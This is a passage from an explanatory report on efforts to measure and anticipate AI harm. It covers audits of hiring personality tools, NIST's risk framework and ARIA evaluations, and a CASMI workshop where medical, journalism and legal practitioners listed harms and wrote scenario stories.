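Humantic AI's figures in the first row come from only 27 applicants because the auditors had to exclude resumes that mentioned LinkedIn, for which the software appeared to fetch and score the LinkedIn profile instead. Even so, correlations this low mean that an applicant's ranking depended heavily on which document the employer used. Crystal also roughly doubled some applicants' "steadiness" scores when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and halved the scores of others. Running the same file twice would not have revealed this problem, because Crystal gave identical scores each time.

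Sloane argued that purely technical audits miss such faults because they usually check whether a tool harms protected groups and don't question the idea behind it. She called the result "audit-washing." A program that gave applicants random scores would select men and women at about the same rate, so it would tend to pass a bias audit even though it would be useless for hiring. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires this kind of audit for automated hiring tools.

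Her argument is right about bias audits but too broad if it covers all technical testing. A rank correlation is a technical test, and any engineer could have run this one. The auditors did need to know, from outside engineering, that employers treat a resume and a LinkedIn profile as interchangeable. Sloane also said that psychologists dispute the whole idea of personality, but the audit doesn't address that dispute, and Rhea and colleagues deliberately took no position on it. Stable scores wouldn't have settled it either, since software that rated people by the length of their surname would also score both documents the same.

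A harm that is hard to measure can also be left out of the law. When advocates asked why New York's law didn't require audits for disability discrimination, they were told that such discrimination would be too hard to measure, according to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

### Automated tests and human judgment

At the July workshop, Jill Crisman, who led UL's Digital Safety Research Institute, said that "we desperately need automated measures of digital safety" covering cybersecurity, privacy, bias and the manipulation of people, as quoted in UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Sponsors Workshop on Measuring Safety in AI*. By contrast, Reva Schwartz, who led work on bias in AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wanted to measure impacts "from the human point of view, alongside of the model output,"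 rather than "in a box or a pipeline."

Crisman's argument is about speed and cost. Gadiraju and colleagues paid participants $450 each, about $25,000 in all, to examine one chatbot that the developer could have replaced the next month. An automated test can be rerun on every new version. But the same study also supports Schwartz, because the usual automated labels would have missed most of what the participants objected to.

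Developers can combine the two, and Schwartz's "alongside" suggests she wanted to. A panel of disabled people could label a sample of a chatbot's stories, and developers could train a classifier on those labels and run it on millions of other stories. The panel would check a fresh sample from time to time, especially after the chatbot changed. If the classifier flagged 2% of the stories and the panel objected to 20%, the developers would know they were measuring the wrong thing.

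Measuring some harms takes more than this. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) splits misinformation into three questions: whether a model's statements are true, whether people believe them, and how they spread. Software can help check the first, but the second requires experiments with people, and the third requires studying the platforms that carry the statements. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

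It is less clear whether AI can also take over the panel's job. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), language models spotted some bias against disabled people, but their explanations lacked nuance and came across as judgmental. In a later study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants agreed with annotations by OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as with those by trained members of the disability community. That is encouraging for recognizing ableist language, a fairly well-defined task, but it doesn't show that a model would have come up with the participants' 33 descriptions by itself. AI judges also need testing like any other instrument, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine them.

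### The Washington workshop on the NIST framework

The October workshop applied these ideas to a government document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had released on January 26, 2023 (Winters and Fergusson, 2023, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*). The framework has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Organizations use Measure to track whether a system is trustworthy, how it affects society and how people work with it. NIST says a trustworthy system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. According to CASMI, the framework also recommends involving independent assessors, users and affected communities in measurement.

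Schwartz had said in July that without validity and reliability the other qualities don't really matter. The two hiring products illustrate her point, because nobody can say whether a personality score is fair to an applicant if it changes with the file format.

CASMI and Jacobs led the workshop together with the Federation of American Scientists and TRAILS, whose local team hosted it at George Washington University. TRAILS lists four subjects for the breakout sessions:

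- **Turning qualitative methods into scores.** Focus groups produce descriptions such as "dehumanizing," and somebody has to decide how to turn these into numbers without losing what the participants meant.
- **Experimental protocols.** Two teams that test the same application with different people need common procedures if they want to compare results.
- **A sociotechnical testbed.** This is a controlled setting in which researchers can watch people use an AI system.
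- **Documentation.** The organizers wanted standards for records that other evaluators could reuse.

The testbed was the most ambitious of the four. Before the two-day meeting, Northwestern McCormick announced in *Workshop to Explore Sociotechnical Standards to Better Manage AI Risks* (2023) that the experts would gather "to create a testbed." Afterward, TRAILS described the work more modestly as helping NIST develop a repeatable method for testing real systems on large numbers of people.

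The hosts don't seem to have published a report. The public record lists the subjects of the breakout sessions but not their conclusions, so it doesn't show whether the participants agreed on, say, how to score a focus group.

### ARIA and later work on measurement

Seven months later, NIST started a program that looks much like that testbed. It announced the pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) on May 28, 2024 (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, *NIST Invites AI Developers to Submit Models for Risk Assessment Testing*, 2024). Schwartz was the first author of the draft plan, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). Nothing public shows what NIST took from the two workshops, and ARIA may well have come about without them, because Schwartz had already said at the July workshop that NIST meant to bring sociotechnical methods into its evaluations.

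NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* explains that in ARIA, people use AI applications in scenarios built around particular risks, and evaluators study what happens. Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe three scenarios (TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder) and three levels of testing: tests of the model, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail) and field testing. Annotators assessed the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires.

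NIST combines these results in a "measurement tree." Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that evaluators can examine specific behaviors or look at an overall score. This is one practical way to combine the scores Crisman wanted with the human evidence Schwartz wanted, although experts, not software, do the annotation in ARIA.

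The overall score has the same weakness as the severity points in the white paper's approach. Suppose annotators give a meal planner 95 out of 100 and its testers give it 60. The overall score is about 78 with equal weights, and about 86 if the annotators' score counts three times as much. The lower branches at least show that the two groups disagreed.

In its pilot report, published in November 2025, NIST (2025) concludes that the trees hold "great promise for future AI evaluations." That conclusion is about the method, not the seven applications. With only seven, the pilot could hardly have shown whether a better score means less harm in ordinary use. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations*, NIST had also planned to share the pilot's data with outside researchers so that they could develop "valid and generalizable societal impact metrics." Evidently it didn't think it had them yet. In 2026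 NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

Wallach, Jacobs and other researchers meanwhile extended measurement modeling to generative AI. They distinguish four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements themselves. For a chatbot that demeans disabled people, the background concept is everything people might mean by "demeaning." The systematized concept is an explicit definition, which might include stories that deny a character any choice. The instrument could be a set of instructions for annotators, and the measurements are the labels they give to particular stories. The second level is the useful addition because disabled people can argue about a written definition without knowing any statistics, and before anyone builds a classifier.

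Wallach is also a co-author of the 2025 paper on an evaluation science, in which Weidinger and colleagues call for tests that track performance in real use, metrics that researchers keep revising, and institutions to support both. They compare this with car safety, where "crashworthiness" first covered the people in the car and later, in Europe, pedestrians and cyclists too. The work will be expensive even when mostly automated. In 2022, one run of HELM, a set of automated tests, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips for the open ones.

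NIST is revising its framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST notes on its website for the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation from March, lists this among the agency's tasks, next to supporting "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models." The framework is voluntary, so companies can still measure misinformation, but they will have one less reason to. It's not yet clear whether the revised framework will keep "fair, with harmful bias managed."

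## Anticipating harm in medicine, journalism and law: the 2024 workshop and what followed

At its fifth workshop, on June 24 and 25, 2024, CASMI asked people from medicine, journalism and law to predict the harm that AI could do. Most of its earlier workshops had been about defining or measuring that harm. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the meeting, and CASMI published its report that September, according to *Outcomes*, the center's list of publications.

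Kristian Hammond, Andrea Lynn Azzo and James Guszcza open CASMI's report by complaining that people discuss AI ethics in terms that are "nearly impossible to operationalize," such as fairness, transparency and bias, and test AI systems without considering how anyone uses them. The authors compare this with seat belts. Cars remind drivers to buckle up because people "forget" to do inconvenient things, which testing the belt alone would not reveal. They also accuse technologists of using the difficulty of predicting problems as an excuse for not trying.

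The complaint about testing is fair, and speakers at the July 2023 workshop had presented good evidence for it, but the complaint about vocabulary goes too far. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute had quantified fairness, and the trouble was that they had chosen different measures. Hammond and his co-authors also rely on the words they object to. "Lack of transparency" appears in their lists of harms for all three professions, and twice in the one for journalism.

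Their remedy is to look at one profession at a time. Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues (2022) had already built this idea into CASMI's original framework in *Separating facts and evaluation*. In 2024, CASMI took the new step of bringing in members of three fields to say what could go wrong there.

### The talks and the Human Impact Scorecard

Guszcza, a data scientist, spoke about "hybrid intelligence," which means designing AI around the needs, behavior and mental limits of the people who work with it. He had worked on a similar project during a residency in March 2023, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Bellagio Residency*. He also moderated a virtual panel with Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical officer; Melissa Goldstein, who teaches health policy at George Washington University; Steven Levy of *Wired*; and Daniel Linna, who teaches law at Northwestern.

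Abigail Jacobs returned to speak about the hidden assumptions in measurement. Reva Schwartz presented ARIA, which NIST had announced four weeks earlier. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, a leading contributor to the AI Incident Database, demonstrated the database and argued for tracking near misses as well as harm.

Ryan Jenkins, the philosopher who had co-written the policing framework, presented a Human Impact Scorecard that he had developed with CASMI's support. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, agree that the usual principles of AI ethics are too vague to apply, but they want to fix this with better measurements. Their method has three steps:

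1. Start from a general theory of what people need to live well. They use the "capabilities approach" of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which includes broad categories such as bodily health, environmental health and freedom of affiliation.
2. Select the capabilities that matter to the goals of the field in question.
3. Choose a measure for each one, which can be a number or a description, and fill in a card for every system under consideration.

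One of their examples is a hospital buyer choosing between two products that detect diabetic eye disease in retina scans. Suppose the hospital screens 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have the disease. Product A misses 50 of them and wrongly flags 475 healthy patients. Product B misses only 25 but wrongly flags 950. (The figures are invented.) A is more accurate overall, at about 95% against 90%, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose it. A scorecard would show the effects on patients' sight separately from the wasted treatment and staff time, and B might then look better.

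But as with the white paper's severity points, somebody still has to decide how much each row counts. Here the buyer has to decide whether catching one more patient is worth 19 needless referrals. Jenkins and Nericcio also acknowledge that "medical AI" is far too broad to assess. An evaluator might have to narrow it to one type of skin cancer with a well-understood prognosis.

### A list of 108 harms

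The participants did three exercises. In the first, each profession's group wrote down as many benefits and harms of AI as it could, sorted them, and mapped them by how much impact they seemed to have. The groups then turned the most important ones into questions beginning with "How might we." CASMI published the lists but not the maps or the questions, so readers can't tell which harms the participants considered most serious.

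The lists contain 46 harms for medicine, 29 for journalism and 33 for law, and many are duplicates. The medical list has three entries on bias, and its entries on "lack of accountability" and "liability issues" use the same example word for word. In the legal list, the concern that only wealthy firms or clients may be able to afford good AI tools appears four times.

Almost all of the 108 entries are also hypothetical. The only one that seems to describe an actual event is about *Bild*, a German tabloid that cut about 200 jobs in 2023 and, according to the report, replaced a range of editorial roles with AI. The shortage of real cases is odd, since the AI Incident Database already contained hundreds and the organizers had invited one of its main contributors.

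The medical group worried that an AI prediction of death might discourage doctors from treating a patient further. The patient could then die for lack of treatment, which would make the model look accurate. The journalists feared that reporters would start to write like AI, following rigid templates, and that AI would get worse as developers trained it on more AI-written text. The lawyers feared that systems trained on old decisions would hold back the law by recommending outdated precedents. They also thought firms might start to judge legal work by the number of cases closed.

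The medical group listed many of the same effects as both benefits and harms. Participants counted consistent decisions as a benefit and "forced homogeneity" as a harm. They expected AI to remove human bias but add its own, and to give doctors more time for patients but reduce contact between them. A standard recommendation is good for a typical patient but bad for an unusual one whose doctor doesn't feel free to depart from it. This supports the paper's argument that nobody can judge a system without knowing how people use it.

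The lists of benefits are weaker evidence because they attribute better care or faster work to dozens of named products without citing results. One product came from Olive AI, which the report notes had shut down in November 2023.

### The man with the dark spot

For the second exercise, participants wrote short stories, most of them set about five years in the future. Each story needed a time and place, characters with goals, and a chain of events that affected the profession. It also had to involve generative AI, predictive analytics (software that forecasts from past data) or a recommendation engine. CASMI published nine stories, one for each combination of profession and technology.

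In one of the medical stories, a busy man named Bill Howard notices a dark spot on his skin and ignores it for a few weeks, until his wife persuades him to visit the local clinic. After a few hours in a waiting room full of people who look much sicker than he does, he sees an exhausted doctor, who orders images of the spot. A machine-learning model classifies it as a benign mole within a few minutes. The doctor immediately agrees, tells Bill not to worry and sends him home.

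Neither of them knows that the model's developers trained it only on images from a different kind of machine. The model learned misleading patterns from slight differences between the sensors, and it classifies every spot at this clinic as benign. Bill's spot grows for a few more months before he gets a second opinion from a dermatologist, who sees at once that it is skin cancer.

The list of medical harms has separate entries for diagnostic errors, poor data and over-reliance on technology, and the story shows how they combine. Only the doctor can catch a wrong answer from the model, but the doctor has no time to examine the spot properly. Crowded clinics are probably also the most eager to buy a fast classifier, so the model is used most where doctors have the least time to check it.

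The story also suggests easy remedies. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 spots are cancerous. A model that always answers "benign" would be right 98% of the time, and most patients would never have a reason to complain. But after 1,000 patients, the clinic's records would show no cancers instead of the expected 20 or so, and anyone who checked would know that something was wrong. Better still, the clinic could test the model on images of known cancers from its own machine before using it on patients.

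In another medical story, the doctor trusts AI too little. An older woman, Granny Smith, wakes up with a terrible cough that her approved medical app can't diagnose. She asks a general chatbot, which suggests she has a serious condition. Her doctor distrusts diagnoses from such chatbots and tells her to rest and check back in two weeks, and she gets worse. A rule that doctors should trust AI less, which would have helped Bill, would not have helped her.

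Hammond and his co-authors say that participants noticed problems that people outside their field might have missed. One of the legal stories supports this. Alice and Bob use a website, DivorceLawyer.ai, instead of lawyers to get divorced. The agreement gives Alice an interest in Bob's retirement plan, but the website doesn't list the documents they must file with his employer to protect her interest. A family lawyer would notice this omission, which most software developers would probably miss.

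In another legal story, a judge types "I find the defendant" and his software suggests "guilty" a tenth of a second later. He then accepts most of the sentence it suggests by pressing Tab. One journalism story makes fun of CASMI. In it, CASMI's researchers discover that tech billionaires are subsidizing the supposedly personalized news that a retiree named Michael receives, and they publish a report that hardly anyone sees.

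The stories are less impressive as predictions. The technical fault in Bill's story was already well known, and CASMI lists a 2023 study of image models that learn misleading patterns of this kind. The paper also claims that the workshop validated scenario writing as a way to anticipate problems, but it didn't, because nobody compared the stories with anything. A simple test would be to have one group write lists and another write stories, then ask outside experts how many plausible harms each group found that the other missed.

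The exercise was apparently meant as "a proof of concept" and not as complete coverage. It met that lower standard by showing that practitioners can write useful stories at a two-day meeting.

Other researchers connected with CASMI have used the method on a larger scale. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos had 106 Americans write stories about the effects of personal chatbots. For *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write pairs of stories, one with the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and one without, and 234 people rated them on measures including severity and plausibility. The workshop had no comparison of this kind. But the ratings only measure what people expect, which may never happen. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (2025), Katzman, Dillahunt and Green also want developers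 to anticipate harm more rigorously, and suggest that regulation could encourage this.

The results also depend on who writes the stories. CASMI's report describes the participants as practitioners, researchers and technologists and doesn't mention patients or legal clients. This was a strange omission after Remi Denton's talk at the July 2023 workshop.

### How each profession hears about harm

In the third exercise, the groups discussed how members of their profession find out that an AI system has harmed someone, and how they would like to find out. The table gives some of their answers.

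| Profession | How its members find out now | What the group wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Data from the Food and Drug Administration on products in use, hospital systems where staff report safety problems, malpractice suits | Compulsory reporting by hospitals and insurers, a registry that tracks medical software in use, a "limitations" document for every model |
| Journalism | Word of mouth, interviews, reader feedback, social media, press releases | Compulsory disclosure by tech companies, training in AI, independent certification of journalists |
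| Law | Investigative journalism, newsletters, friends at law firms and tech companies, official accident reports | Incident reporting laws, a repository of cases, whistleblower protection, review conferences |

Only medicine has organized channels for reporting harm, and most of them are for drugs, vaccines and medical mistakes in general. Lawyers rely heavily on journalists to learn about harm, and journalists rely on word of mouth. If newsrooms lose reporters to AI, as the journalists feared, lawyers will hear about fewer cases. The lawyers' group seems to have anticipated this, since it asked for funding for investigative journalism.

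Hammond and his co-authors are more optimistic. They write that ethics complaints and legal audits do for law, and fact-checking does for journalism, what incident reporting does for medicine. But the lawyers had put neither complaints nor audits on their list of sources, and fact-checkers, who look for errors in published work, don't normally record who was harmed by an error or which AI system caused it.

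The lawyers' group had the most detailed proposals. It wanted the American Bar Association to run a searchable repository of AI incidents and their outcomes. It also wanted legal protection for employees who expose unethical uses of AI, and penalties for vendors who overpromise. Malpractice insurers could require law firms to take precautions.

The group also wanted lawyers to learn from AI errors the way doctors learn from deaths and complications, by reviewing them at morbidity and mortality conferences. But a lawyer who describes a mistake at such a meeting may give a client evidence for a malpractice suit. The group's proposals would protect whistleblowers and reduce the stigma of bad results, but they include no legal protection for people who report their own mistakes. The medical group had anticipated a similar problem and asked for legal protection for the data that researchers share.

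The lawyers mainly asked for laws requiring companies to report AI malfunctions that harm consumers. Such laws would work for a car crash but probably not for a case like Bill's. The clinic thought his diagnosis was correct, and the dermatologist may not have known that a model was involved, so nobody would have filed a report. The medical group's registry would catch such faults better because it would track how well the software performs after hospitals start using it.

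Some governments have since passed incident reporting laws, although there is no sign that CASMI played any part in them. A California law of September 2025 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, with a 72-hour limit. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks from very large models. Neither would cover a small skin-cancer classifier at a local clinic, so the lawyers still do not have what they asked for.

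### CASMI's plans and its record since 2024

CASMI wanted to turn the workshop into a permanent system for collecting cases. It would ask professional organizations to gather examples through their existing channels and give their members a tool for writing scenarios. People at professional schools, starting with Northwestern's schools of law, medicine and journalism, would check and analyze the cases. An editorial staff would then write case studies for executives, design documents for developers, policy briefs for regulators, and descriptions for practitioners.

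Separate documents make sense. If Bill's case were real, developers would need to know that a new type of camera can ruin a classifier's performance, while doctors would need to know how to check whether the model suits their own machine. Verifying the cases would be harder. A law professor can judge whether an account of an AI error is plausible, but confirming it may require the client's confidential files, just as confirming a medical case may require a patient's confidential records.

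CASMI also wanted to add the invented scenarios to the AI Incident Database. Adding them would let the database cover harms that haven't happened yet, but would make it a less reliable record of real events unless the editors clearly labeled every invented case.

None of these tools or documents seems to have appeared. In July 2026, the workshop report was still the newest item on CASMI's outcomes page, and the latest entries on its *News* page were from December 2024. Neither page mentions a later workshop.

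In November 2024, the center won a Chicago Innovation Award, one of 22 chosen from 350 nominations. In December, Hammond commented on hospitals' use of speech-to-text software, such as OpenAI's Whisper, to transcribe patients' consultations. He said that people push such tools forward even when they know what might go wrong. The workshop's medical group had listed transcription errors as a harm six months earlier.

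What CASMI has done since is less clear. MDS-Rely's *2025 Chicago Summer Forum* still listed Hammond as the center's director for a keynote scheduled for May 28, 2025. In June 2026 CASMI's home page still described semiannual workshops and the collaboration with UL, but Northwestern University's *Upcoming Events for CASMI* listed no events. UL's original funding would have run out around 2025 unless UL renewed it. That could explain the lack of news, or the website may just not have been updated.
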